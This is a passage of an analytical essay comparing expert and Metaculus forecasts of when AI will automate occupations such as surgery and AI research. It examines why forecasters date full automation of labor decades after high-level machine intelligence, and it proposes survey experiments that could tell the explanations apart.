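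Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, publishes employment forecasts for 15 US occupations in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* and scores them against official statistics. Anyone can take part, so this is not strictly an expert panel, but five professional forecasters with strong records also contribute and explain their reasoning. The published forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent predictions.

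On December 5, 2026, Metaculus showed these forecasts for nine of the occupations. The range in the third column runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the combined forecast.

| Occupation | Change in employment, 2025 to 2035 | Range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% | 56 |
| Engineers | +4.9% | −8.0% to +22.8% | 52 |
| Physicians | +4.0% | −5.1% to +13.3% | 50 |
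| Construction workers | −0.7% | −16.3% to +11.6% | 48 |
| K-12 teachers | −3.3% | −13.1% to +4.3% | 48 |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% | 53 |
| Laborers and movers | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% | 49 |
| Financial specialists | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% | 48 |
| Software developers | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% | 61 |

The forecasters are very unsure about this order. Nursing is the only one of the 15 occupations whose range lies entirely on one side of zero, and even that range slightly overlaps the range for software developers.

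The forecasts have also changed since the hub opened. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* listed software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives for services as the three occupations with the worst prospects, with an expected average loss of 17.2% by 2035. Those three were still at the bottom in December, but their expected average loss had shrunk to 9.6%. Restaurant servers and teachers had gone from expected growth to a small expected decline, and engineers and physicians had replaced them in the top three.

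The forecasters consider much more than what machines can do. They expect only a mild decline for teachers because parents and schools will want a person in the classroom, even though researchers rate much of a teacher's work as suited to AI. A professional forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Software Developers* puts software development "#1 on the chopping block", partly because it has almost no chance of legal protection. For warehouse workers, the forecasters do take machines' abilities into account. They expect robots to start replacing these workers by 2035, although researchers rate the work as little exposed to AI because it is physical.

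The pay forecasts are another sign that the hub is not measuring full automation. Metaculus forecasters expect the median hourly wage of software developers to be 9.7% higher in 2035 than in 2025. If machines could do everything a developer does more cheaply by then, employers would have little reason to pay developers more.

### Why the panels disagree about computing

Metaculus forecasters expect software developers to lose the most jobs. ESPAI's respondents could name the same occupation among the last to be fully automated, and both groups could be right. If AI doubles what each developer can produce and demand for software rises by only 50%, a quarter of the jobs disappear. The remaining developers might still do work that no machine can, and ESPAI's final-occupation question is about when machines can do that work too.

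The two groups may also have had different jobs in mind, since ESPAI's total for computing and mathematics doesn't separate developers from mathematicians and researchers. Metaculus has no forecast for AI researchers, so its figures can't be used to check their place at the end of ESPAI's list. ESPAI's respondents answered in 2023, and three more years of AI coding tools may have changed their minds about developers.

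The agreement about medicine is less solid than it looks, for much the same reason. Hospitals may employ more doctors in 2035 because there are more patients or because the law requires a doctor to sign off on treatment, and neither would show that surgery is hard to automate. The agreement about truck drivers is better evidence because Pew's experts appear to have been thinking about the technology itself.

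Four of the exercises compare as follows:

| Panel | What it judged | Soonest or most affected | Latest or least affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Feasibility | Retail salespeople, truck drivers | AI researchers, with surgeons just before them |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Risk of automation within 20 years | 37 of 70 occupations, unranked | Work needing manipulation, creativity or social intelligence |
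| Pew, 2024 | Fewer jobs within 20 years | Cashiers, truck drivers | Musicians, teachers and doctors among the less affected |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | Employment in 2035 | Software developers, financial specialists | Registered nurses, engineers |

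## The view that the last occupations are much harder to automate

Respondents may give a late date for full automation of labor (FAOL) because they believe a small share of work is so hard to automate that it will take up most of the time needed to automate everything. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) found a similar pattern among people at three AI conferences. The attendees' median forecasts were that machines would be able to do 90% of paid tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years.

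ESPAI's respondents could enter only numbers for when the four named jobs would be automated, so the reasons have to come from the work itself and from what other experts have said about it. Respondents placed surgeon and AI researcher last, and these two jobs seem hard to automate for different reasons.

### Why surgery looks hard

Surgeons cut and sew soft tissue, which stretches, slips and bleeds, and no two patients have quite the same anatomy. A factory robot can repeat one movement because every part arrives in the same shape and place. A robot surgeon would have to work out by sight and touch how hard it can pull on a particular blood vessel, and adjust as the vessel moves. Frey and Osborne listed this kind of manipulation as a barrier to automation.

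Robots also have little data to learn from. Language models learned to write from existing text, but a robot needs records of movements and their results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes a roboticist on the panel who calls the field "severely data restricted". Another panelist pointed out that collecting the data requires using robots in real settings, which is hard to do on a large scale. Developers of surgical robots would have to rely mostly on simulations and recordings of human surgeons, because a robot that learned by trial and error would be learning on patients.

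Recordings of operations contain few emergencies. A complication that occurs once in 1,000 operations would appear about ten times in 10,000 recordings, and those ten cases might have little in common. A surgeon who has never seen a complication can still reason about it from general knowledge of the body. Some LEAP panelists doubt that AI will soon be able to do the same, because they think current systems are inherently bad at situations unlike their training data.

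The work also leaves little room for mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about what still prevents AI from doing most cognitive work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* includes reliability among the obstacles, partly because small errors add up over a long task. If an operation had 200 steps and a robot got each one right 99.9% of the time, only 82% of its operations would be free of errors. Raising that to 99.9% would require the robot to fail at no more than about one step in 200,000.

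This example sets too high a standard for the robot, since surgeons also make mistakes and usually repair them. ESPAI's definition requires a machine to outperform human workers, not to be perfect. But "better" could mean better on average or better in every kind of case. A robot might save more lives overall because it makes fewer mistakes in routine operations, yet do worse than a surgeon when something unusual goes wrong. A respondent who thinks a machine must also handle the unusual cases will give a later date.

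These are good reasons to expect surgery to be automated after truck driving, but they don't explain why the FAOL forecast is so much later. In the 2016 survey, the aggregate forecast was 37 years for surgeons and 122 years for FAOL. Most of the wait for FAOL must come from work that respondents consider harder to automate than surgery.

### Why AI research looks hard

AI researchers spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, which AI already does well. The argument that their job will be automated late is that the rest of it is harder to automate: deciding which problems are worth working on, judging results that have no clear score, and having new ideas.

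The lack of a clear score matters because developers use such scores to train AI. When software can check answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, a model can attempt huge numbers of problems and developers can reward it for correct answers. AISI points out that many important decisions offer no such signal, because their results take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to any one choice. For example, if it takes two years to find out whether a research topic was worth pursuing, a model can't practice on a million topics.

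Research projects are also long. AISI cites a finding by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organization that tests AI systems, that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2030 and reach four-year projects a little over three years later. The trend may not hold, and success half the time is a low standard, but anyone who expects the trend to continue can't use the length of projects as a reason to think automating the job of AI researcher is many decades away.

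Most of AISI's interviewees agreed that AI's failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming. AI agents built to write papers had mostly recycled existing ideas or followed uninteresting ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), one LEAP panelist made the same complaint about mathematics, writing that AI could get new results from known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

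That complaint was about the AI systems of 2025, and the panel as a whole did not expect it to hold for long. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. If that forecast is right, it is hard to justify a date in the next century by citing AI's lack of originality in mathematics. Solving such a problem would be weaker evidence that AI could do the other parts of a researcher's job, because mathematicians chose these problems long ago and others can check a proof.

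AISI mainly interviewed people who think that larger versions of current systems could be enough to automate most cognitive work. Even these relatively optimistic experts saw serious obstacles, so the obstacles are probably real. But they were describing near-term obstacles, and AISI reports significant progress on all of them.

Some researchers think AI research is mostly engineering. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, most of them AI researchers at universities or leading AI companies. Seventeen described a path on which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. A research scientist at a leading company said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine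 learning research. Field and colleagues recruited partly from people who had written papers on self-improving AI, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, so the sample leans toward people interested in the idea. The disagreement is about how much of the job remains once AI can write the code and run the experiments.

### Which limitations experts expect to remain in 2030

In LEAP's first wave, panelists proposed limitations of current AI systems, which the organizers sorted into seven groups. In the second, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts to forecast what percentage of the panel would agree, at the end of 2030, that each was still serious. A limitation is serious if it continues to constrain the economic value or real-world impact of the best AI systems.

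| Limitation | Expected share of panel calling it serious (median expert) | Middle half of experts' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Judging and correcting its own thinking, and continuing to learn | 55% | 30% to 70% |
| Robotics and the physical world | 50% | 30% to 75% |
| Handling tasks unlike its training | 50% | 25% to 60% |
| False or invented information | 35% | 20% to 60% |
| Shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding | 30% | 20% to 57% |
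| Working with other AI systems | 30% | 10% to 40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10% to 40% |

The top three fit the two late jobs well. A surgeon needs skilled hands and must cope with cases nobody has seen before and notice when an operation is going wrong. A researcher has to recognize a misleading result and know when to give up on an idea. Many panelists considered this ability to judge one's own thinking the main unsolved problem. One wrote that they did not know how to solve it with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and that "serious fundamental advances are needed."

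The experts disagreed widely, though. For robotics, a tenth of them expected fewer than 20% of the panel to call the limitation serious, and another tenth expected more than 90% to do so. The optimists pointed to driverless taxis, and one described a Waymo car as a robot on wheels. Driving through traffic is quite different from sewing an artery, but it shows that machines can cope with a messy physical setting.

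The larger difficulty for this view is explaining the FAOL date of 2116. If robots are still clumsy in 2030 but skilled by 2045, the LEAP answers would be right, yet they would not explain the 2116 date. They help explain it only if the remaining problems need breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. Some panelists think this is the case. They described the limitations as closely linked and said that overcoming them would take entirely new designs for AI systems. Someone who believes this could reasonably spread their forecast over a century, but would have to admit that the breakthrough might come in ten years.

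### Why all occupations take longer than any one of them

FAOL could come late even if no single job is especially hard, because it arrives only when machines can do the slowest job. Suppose there are ten jobs and each has an 80% chance of becoming automatable within 50 years. If the jobs are independent, so that progress on one reveals nothing about the others, the chance that all ten are automatable by then is

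0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

If instead they stand or fall together, because a single advance would make all of them automatable, the chance is still 80%.

The truth probably lies in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone invents a general method within 50 years that can automate all ten jobs, and that without it each job has an independent 60% chance of being automated. Each job then has an 80% chance overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), while the chance that all ten are automated is about 50%.

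The effect on dates can be large. If each of the ten jobs has a constant yearly chance of becoming automatable until it does, an 80% chance within 50 years means an even chance after about 22 years. An even chance that all ten are automatable takes 84 years if the jobs are independent. Frey and Osborne classified 702 occupations. Even if each had a 99% chance of being automatable by a given date, the chance that all of them would be is less than 0.1% if they were independent.

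Forecasters may also not know which jobs will be the last to be automated. Murphy and colleagues quote a panelist who thought the economy probably contains thousands of bottlenecks, perhaps millions, that will become visible only when everything around them speeds up. The panelist was explaining why AI's economic impact would be slow, but there could also be hidden bottlenecks in what machines are able to do. A cautious respondent might give a later FAOL date to allow for some difficult job that nobody has thought of.

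But there is little evidence that respondents reasoned this way. In 2016, their median date for FAOL was about the same as for the one late job they had named themselves. Accounting for the uncertainty in when many different jobs would be automated should have given a later date than for any single job, unless respondents felt sure which job would be last or expected the late jobs to be automated at about the same time.

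The dates for a 10% chance don't fit well either. In the example with ten independent jobs, the chance that a single job has been automated reaches 10% after about 3 years, and the chance that all ten have been reaches 10% after 49, fifteen times as long. At the 50% point the ratio is only about four. If respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had pictured one typical job and the FAOL group had combined many independent ones, the ratio between their dates should also have been much larger at 10% than at 50%. In 2023 it was 3.5 at 10% and 3.9 at 50%. This suggests that most of the FAOL group had one hard job in mind, or a general sense that the event was far away. The test is not decisive, because the early part of an average of many people's curves depends heavily on the few who expect everything soon.

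### Testing the view against the HLMI answers

The HLMI question also contains the word "every", so HLMI depends on the last task to be automated, just as FAOL depends on the last occupation. If no machine can repair a torn artery in an emergency, for example, HLMI has not been reached. If a few tasks are much harder to automate than the rest, they should therefore delay both milestones by about the same amount.

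To explain the gap, the tail view must also assume that respondents think of the hardest work only when asked about jobs. This is plausible because "task" suggests something small and well defined, and the HLMI question gives no examples of difficult tasks. AI Impacts asks the FAOL question, however, right after asking about particular hard jobs.

Some of the dates support this claim. In 2023 the aggregate forecast for HLMI was 2047, but the forecasts were 2050 for solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem and some time after 2053 for automating the work of surgeons. HLMI covers all tasks, so it can't arrive before the hardest ones are automated, and the group asked about HLMI does not seem to have been thinking of those. The mathematics comparison is weak, since the dates are only three years apart and human workers hardly ever solve such problems. Surgery is a better example because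 people perform it every day.

This second claim makes the tail view partly an explanation based on how the questions were worded. Unlike other such explanations, it treats the later date as the better one, because respondents gave it with the difficult cases in mind. The organizers could test this by asking some of the HLMI group to name the hardest task they can think of before giving a date. If their answers moved most of the way to 2116, the tail view would have much stronger support.

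One ESPAI question is almost directly about the last occupations to be automated. According to AI Impacts, 282 respondents in 2023 assumed that HLMI exists and estimated how soon afterwards machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty.

FAOL doesn't require machines to be vastly better at all professions, so the typical answer to this question implies that full automation would probably arrive within thirty years of HLMI, less than half of the 69-year gap. This question mentions professions, so the word alone doesn't make people expect a delay of most of a century. The low figure for two years is still consistent with a shorter delay for the last occupations, though some of that delay may reflect the added requirement that machines be "vastly"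 better.

Another 298 people gave a median 80% chance that HLMI would dramatically increase the rate of technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten, within thirty years. At ten times the current speed, 69 years of work on the hardest jobs would take about seven. Someone who expects both the speed-up and the 69 years would need to think that automating the last jobs depends on something faster research can't provide, such as patient trials that take years.

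These answers fit the last jobs taking perhaps one to three decades to automate much better than they fit 69 years, so it is hard to treat 69 years as a considered estimate.

### Whether AI researchers overrate their own field

Respondents expect their own profession, and others close to it, to be automated last. They may know from experience why this work is hard, but they may also overestimate its difficulty, because people like to think their own work takes rare talent.

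A third possibility is that AI researchers' predicted date for automating their own job is reasonable, but their dates for other jobs, such as truck driver and salesperson, are too early. One LEAP panelist, explaining why AI would change the world more slowly than company leaders predict, paraphrased an old saying that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". AI researchers know how often experiments fail for obscure reasons, but they may never have had to calm an angry customer or back a truck into a badly designed loading dock.

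Some evidence suggests that expertise makes people see particular problems, not just problems in general. LEAP's experts expected faster AI progress than the public on most questions, but they were clearly more pessimistic about three of the seven limitations. The public's median forecast was between 25% and 35% for every limitation, while the experts gave 50% or more for robotics, unfamiliar tasks and AI's ability to judge its own thinking. The experts forecast only 20% for memory, which they would have had no reason to do if they merely wanted to make their field sound difficult.

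Other evidence suggests that people who know a job well do not always expect it to be automated late. Field and colleagues found that academics were more skeptical of explosive AI progress than researchers at leading AI companies, who also do AI research for a living. Anthropic's employees, as described above, expect AI to be able to do most of their current work by 2030. People at these companies may see more of what AI can do, or optimists may be more likely to work there. Either way, ESPAI's result could depend on who answered, since people in industry were underrepresented among its respondents.

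In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between how long people had worked in their field and when they expected HLMI. If long experience of research made its difficulties clearer, veterans might have given later dates, although forecasts of when AI researchers' jobs will be automated would test this better than forecasts of HLMI.

At the rate of progress respondents reported, the median area of AI would reach human level in 19 years. An area is something like speech recognition, and a system can recognize speech as well as a person long before it can do the job of the researcher who built it. So the 19-year figure doesn't imply that respondents expect their own work to be automated soon.

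A better test would be to ask people in several professions to predict when the same jobs will be automated. If surgeons put surgery last, electricians put electrical work last and AI researchers put AI research last, the order would mostly reflect who was answering. If surgeons and electricians also put AI research last, pride in their own work would be unlikely to explain their answers, though AI research's reputation for difficulty might. The organizers could also remove "AI researcher" from the grid for half of the respondents, to see whether fewer then named a job in computing.

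AI's actual progress will eventually provide another test of whether the respondents overrated the difficulty of their own field. They predicted when AI would be able to do several machine learning tasks, such as replicating a published study, and physical tasks, such as folding laundry and wiring a house. If AI does the machine learning tasks well before the predicted dates but does the physical tasks on time or late, then they overrated their field's difficulty.

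## The view that the wording produces the gap

The difficulty of the last few jobs can't by itself explain why respondents expect full automation of labor (FAOL) decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because HLMI covers the hardest work too. Several people who have worked on the survey or its data suspect that AI Impacts is asking about practically the same event twice, and that respondents give different dates because of each question's wording and what they read before it.

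The argument has five steps:

1. Every occupation consists of tasks.
2. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can therefore do every occupation better and more cheaply.
3. So FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.
4. AI Impacts assigns respondents to the two questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same beliefs about AI.
5. If two such groups give dates 69 years apart, most of the difference must come from the questions.

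In *Some survey results!*, a blog post about the first survey, Grace (2017) describes FAOL as "logically required to be before HLMI". The reasoning is that jobs include only some of all tasks, so machines could master every job while still being unable to do some other task.

Anyone who accepts this must think FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given year t:

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

If the rule holds for every respondent, it also holds for the average of their curves, but the 2023 forecasts break it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, on the published curves, the chance of HLMI reaches 20% in 2031 and the chance of FAOL only does so in 2051. By 2047, the chance of HLMI is 50%, while the chance of FAOL is roughly 17%.

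However, random assignment doesn't show which feature of the questions matters, or prove that anyone made a mistake. If people use "task" to mean less than everything a worker does, machines could do every task but not every occupation, and both groups could be right because they were predicting different events.

### Two jobs that come after "every task"

The forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers are inconsistent in the same way. When Grace and colleagues put the 2023 milestones in order of date, both jobs come after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but did not give them an even chance of being able to do a surgeon's job until after 2053. Surgery is a small part of all human work, so the forecasts, read literally, imply that machines will be able to do all human work before they can do surgery.

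A few especially hard occupations can't explain the gap. If surgery is so hard that machines won't master it until 2060, they can't do every task before 2060 either.

The conflict is larger for AI researchers, and it was already present in the first survey, in 2016. Respondents educated in North America expected the job of AI researcher to be automated 50 years after HLMI, and those educated in Asia expected it 79 years after.

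The 2016 forecasts for surgeons and HLMI were consistent, with surgeons expected to be automated in 2053 and HLMI expected in 2061. By 2023, the HLMI date had moved 14 years earlier and the date for surgeons had moved later, which put surgeons after HLMI. Respondents asked about HLMI may have been reacting to the new language models, while those asked about surgeons saw little reason to. That would make sense if "every task" made people think mainly of the work that language models do.

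Different people gave the dates for HLMI and for the two jobs, so these figures don't show that any individual held contradictory beliefs. The single tasks allow a better check, because they were in a separate part of the AI Impacts questionnaire and some respondents dated both HLMI and a task. About 250 people dated each task in 2023, and roughly two-thirds of respondents had received the HLMI question, so perhaps 150 people dated both HLMI and the wiring of a new house. Anyone who put the wiring after HLMI wasn't taking "every task" literally. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so other researchers could count how many did.

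### Starting from a very late job

Before respondents estimate when FAOL will happen, they enter fifteen numbers about particular jobs. The last three are for a job they picked as one of the last to be automated. These numbers could influence the FAOL date through anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number already in mind.

In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among those who saw the 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

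In the FAOL series, the early dates respondents give for truck drivers and salespeople should pull their FAOL answer earlier, while the date they give for the self-chosen job should pull it later. The self-chosen job is the more likely anchor, because respondents have just dated it and it resembles what the FAOL question asks about.

The answers stay close to it. The median forecasts for the two were similar in 2016, and both moved more than 30 years closer between 2022 and 2023, while the forecast for HLMI moved only 12 years closer.

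This closeness could also arise without anchoring, because a careful respondent who had named the last job to be automated would give the same date for both. Anchoring on the self-chosen job also doesn't explain why respondents give that job such a late date.

One possible reason is that respondents had to search for a hard job. Imagine a respondent who considers twenty difficult occupations that machines will all master in 50 years. The respondent's guesses are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 years. On average, the latest of the twenty guesses will be about 87 years. The respondent will name the job with that guess and must then put FAOL at least as far away. The delay comes from selecting the largest error, so it would appear even if no occupation were harder than the others.

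People asked about HLMI could make the same mistake if they searched for the hardest task, but their question doesn't include an instruction to do so. The 2016 medians suggest that searching for the hardest job may matter. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median for automating the job of AI researcher was 50 years, only ten years longer than for HLMI, and the big jump came with the job respondents chose themselves. In the fixed-years group, the gap had already appeared at AI researcher. Respondents gave that job a 1% chance of being automated within 20 years, while the HLMI group gave HLMI a 10% chance.

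Researchers have seen much larger effects from numbers that people read before answering. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe that could destroy humanity's future. The answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the organizers asked the question, and were far lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less susceptible to these effects because they know the subject and are used to working with numbers.

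### Listing the jobs that could hold out

Even without any anchoring, naming particular jobs could also make FAOL seem further off. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. An event tends to seem more likely when its description is "unpacked" into particular cases. In one of their experiments, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths have natural causes. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, which added up to 73%.

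In the theory, each description has a level of support, s, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, when B is the alternative, is

P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Let A be "machines can do every job by 2047" and B be "at least one job still needs a person". If each has a support of 10, the probability of A is 10/20, or 50%. Asking about surgeons, AI researchers and a job the respondent chooses unpacks B into three ways it could be true. If these have supports of 12, 18 and 20, B has a total support of 50, and the probability of A falls to 10/60, or 17%.

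These numbers are invented to match the survey, in which the 2047 forecasts are 50% for HLMI and about 17% for FAOL. For the list of jobs to produce that difference by itself, it would have to make the case for B five times as strong. In the experiment on causes of death, the separate estimates added up to only about a quarter more than the single estimate. Unpacking therefore probably makes the forecasts for FAOL later, but is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

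The direction of the effect depends on what the list contains. Support theory would predict an earlier date if respondents first read about several ways AI might improve quickly. The HLMI question contains no list of either kind.

In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through specific examples may have shifted respondents' expectations in general. The existing data could be used to test this, because both groups went on to estimate when AI would be able to do individual tasks. If the list of jobs had made people more cautious about AI as a whole, the FAOL group should have given later dates than the HLMI group for tasks such as folding laundry. If the two groups gave similar dates, the effect would be limited to questions about jobs.

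### The missing assumption about science

Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisrupted, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or other disasters. That could only make the FAOL forecasts later, which is the direction of the gap, but disruption would have to be extremely likely to explain it.

Suppose both groups had the same beliefs about technology, and the FAOL group also considered disasters that would end AI research for good. If the risk of such a disaster doesn't depend on how fast AI is advancing, then

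P(FAOL by t) = P(HLMI by t) × P(no disaster before then).

The published curves give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 17% chance, which is about 34% of the HLMI figure. For disasters to explain that gap, the FAOL group would have to put the chance of one by 2047 at about two-thirds. They would have to put the chance of one by 2031 at more than half, because HLMI has a 20% chance by that year and FAOL has less than 10%. Disasters that only delayed research would have to be even more likely to have the same effect.

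Nothing else in the survey suggests that AI researchers are this gloomy. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of HLMI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. That is far below two-thirds, though it isn't a direct check because the question concerns what happens after HLMI.

The essay *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by a former AI Impacts employee who was not deeply involved in the surveys, also doubts this explanation. It finds that nuclear war, catastrophic climate change and a pandemic much worse than COVID are not likely enough, in the time available, to explain the gap. The gap was already 77 years in 2016, before PauseAI, the best-known group calling for a pause, existed, which counts against the idea that respondents expected campaigners to stop AI development. The essay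 also doubts that most respondents read the questions closely enough to notice that one of them lacked the assumption.

### A framing effect of known size

The idea that wording matters this much is harder to dismiss because respondents' answers also changed with the framing of a single question. In 2023, the expected wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years in the fixed-years framing and 17 years in the fixed-probabilities framing, although the question was otherwise the same.

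Gruetzemacher and colleagues objected in 2019 that the 2016 survey included no statistical analysis to support this framing effect. The objection is weaker now because the effect appeared again in 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 comparison had about 850 people in each group.

This framing can't cause the HLMI–FAOL gap, since AI Impacts uses both forms for both questions and combines them. By mistake, the longest period in the fixed-years form is 40 years for HLMI but 50 for FAOL. A respondent who wrote "50%" in the last box without noticing the period would date FAOL ten years later than HLMI. But this could affect only the half of respondents who got the fixed-years form, and the fixed-probabilities group also shows a large gap.

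The framing effect gives a measure of how far a change in a question's form can move these answers. If asking about occupations also doubled the wait, the forecast for FAOL would be 2071, 48 years away compared with 24 for HLMI. The actual forecast is 93 years, almost four times as long as for HLMI. The difference between tasks and occupations is therefore much larger than the framing effect AI Impacts has measured, so either several wording effects are adding up or the two questions differ in substance.

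Adamczewski concludes from the comparison that AI Impacts should combine HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question, since it already combines the two forms of each question. Pooling them gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. When the dates stay separate, people mostly repeat the earlier one. Of seven academic articles that reported either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date.

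Pooling makes sense only if both groups were trying to date the same event. Otherwise, the pooled date of 2073 doesn't estimate when either event will happen. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on this question "undefined or unstable" and decline to average it.

### Whether a job is more than its tasks

The main reply to the wording view is that the second step of the argument is false, because a job is more than a set of tasks. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggests that respondents may think of a task as narrow and well specified, while an occupation also includes responsibilities too broad or vague to count as tasks. The author's best guess is that the gap is related to what people imagine a task to be.

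Even Katja Grace, who thinks HLMI should imply FAOL, expects a job to be automated later than a task with a similar name. In the 2017 post, she warns readers not to compare the survey's dates for "math research" and "AI researcher", because the occupation "math researcher" would come later than the single task. Besides proving theorems, mathematicians teach, review other people's work and decide which problems their students should try.

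In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane described jobs as combinations of tasks and argued that computers replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in others. In a 2015 article, Autor added that employers often can't split a job into separate tasks without a serious loss of quality. A nurse who takes a patient's blood pressure also notices that the patient seems confused, which a machine that only measured blood pressure would miss.

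That explains well why jobs survive when machines can do some of their tasks, but it is less helpful for explaining the HLMI–FAOL gap, which concerns machines that can do all of them. Such a machine could take a patient's blood pressure and notice that the patient is confused, so nobody would have to split the job.

Another economic model leads to the same conclusion. In 1993 Michael Kremer described production as a series of steps in which one failure can ruin the whole product, as a faulty seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a worker gets step i right with probability qᵢ, and the steps are independent, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

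q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

If a machine is more likely to succeed at every step of a job, it is also more likely to succeed at the whole job. Likewise, if it costs less at every step, it costs less overall.

The calculation fails if combining the steps is itself hard. A machine might do each step well when a person gives it clear instructions, yet be poor at deciding what to do next or at dropping a plan that no longer makes sense. A surgeon has to decide whether to operate, arrange for the right people to be there, and keep track of a patient's recovery while treating others. Someone who pictures tasks as separate exercises would not count this coordination as part of any task, and would reasonably expect occupations to take longer to automate than tasks.

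People who defend this reply also point to responsibility and trust. A hospital wants somebody to answer for a mistake, and patients may want a person to treat them. But respondents were told to set these considerations aside. Both questions exclude intrinsic advantages of being human, such as patients preferring a surgeon simply because the surgeon is human. A legal requirement that a person sign off on an operation concerns adoption. Trust counts only where it depends on how well the machine performs, and a machine that performs better than any surgeon meets that condition.

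So coordination is the best candidate for what a job involves beyond its separate tasks. But it could explain a 69-year gap only if it were extraordinarily hard to automate. If machines could do every separate task, some would already be better than people at AI research tasks and at writing plans and schedules, and their developers could use them to work on whatever was missing.

The word "occupation" alone is also unlikely to be the cause, because neither LEAP's question about occupations nor ESPAI's question about "all professions" produced such late answers. About a third of the people who answered the ESPAI question had just gone through the list of hard jobs, so comparing their answers with the others' would help show whether the list made a difference.

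### Readings that bring in robots or employers

AI Impacts tests its questions by watching people take the survey and explain aloud what they think the questions mean. Based on this testing, Grace and colleagues suggest two other ways respondents may have understood the questions differently. Some may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Others may have taken FAOL to require that employers actually use the machines.

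On the first reading, HLMI would be a forecast about mental work and FAOL a forecast about both mental and physical work, so robotics would have to account for the 69-year gap. Yet respondents gave robots an even chance of being able to wire a new house by 2040, the latest date for any physical task on the list. The reading also can't explain why respondents expected AI researchers to be automated later than HLMI, since AI researchers do nearly all their work at a computer.

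Thinking about adoption is a more natural mistake, because "full automation of labor" sounds like something that has happened to the economy, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of machines. In their account of the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues described the FAOL question as one that "emphasized consequences for employment".

However, respondents had read two instructions to think about feasibility, and their dates for individual jobs suggest that most of them followed the instructions at first. In 2023 they gave an even chance that truck drivers' work would be automatable within about 12 years, which would be very fast if they meant that companies would have replaced every driver by then.

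The words "full automation of labor" could have made some people think about adoption, but this can explain little of the gap, because respondents saw the phrase only after dating the job they had chosen themselves. In 2016 that job already had a median of 100 years. If respondents were thinking about employers, they must have started before they read the phrase. Some may have had adoption in mind from the moment they considered a late job such as doctor or manager.

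A reader who commented on *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* proposes that some respondents were avoiding an uncomfortable thought. If machines did all the work, they would also run companies and make political decisions, and people who think of AI as a tool might push their forecasts for that into the next century. But the reader also points out that "all tasks" includes those decisions. The explanation therefore works only if respondents thought of chief executives when they read "labor" but not when they read "task".

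### Experiments that could separate the explanations

AI Impacts could help show what causes the gap by changing the order of its questions for some respondents. The table gives the expected effect of each change if the list of hard jobs causes the gap, and if the cause is instead people's belief that a job is more than its tasks.

| Change to the survey | If the list of jobs causes the gap | If people see a job as more than its tasks |
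|---|---|---|
| Ask about FAOL before any particular job | FAOL moves much closer to HLMI | FAOL stays near its current date |
| Leave out the self-chosen job | FAOL moves earlier | FAOL changes little |
| Put the list of jobs before the HLMI question | HLMI moves much later | HLMI changes little |
| Ask the same people about both HLMI and FAOL, after the same list | The two dates come out close together | People keep them far apart |

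Adding the assumption about undisrupted science to the FAOL question would test that explanation too, and would take one sentence.

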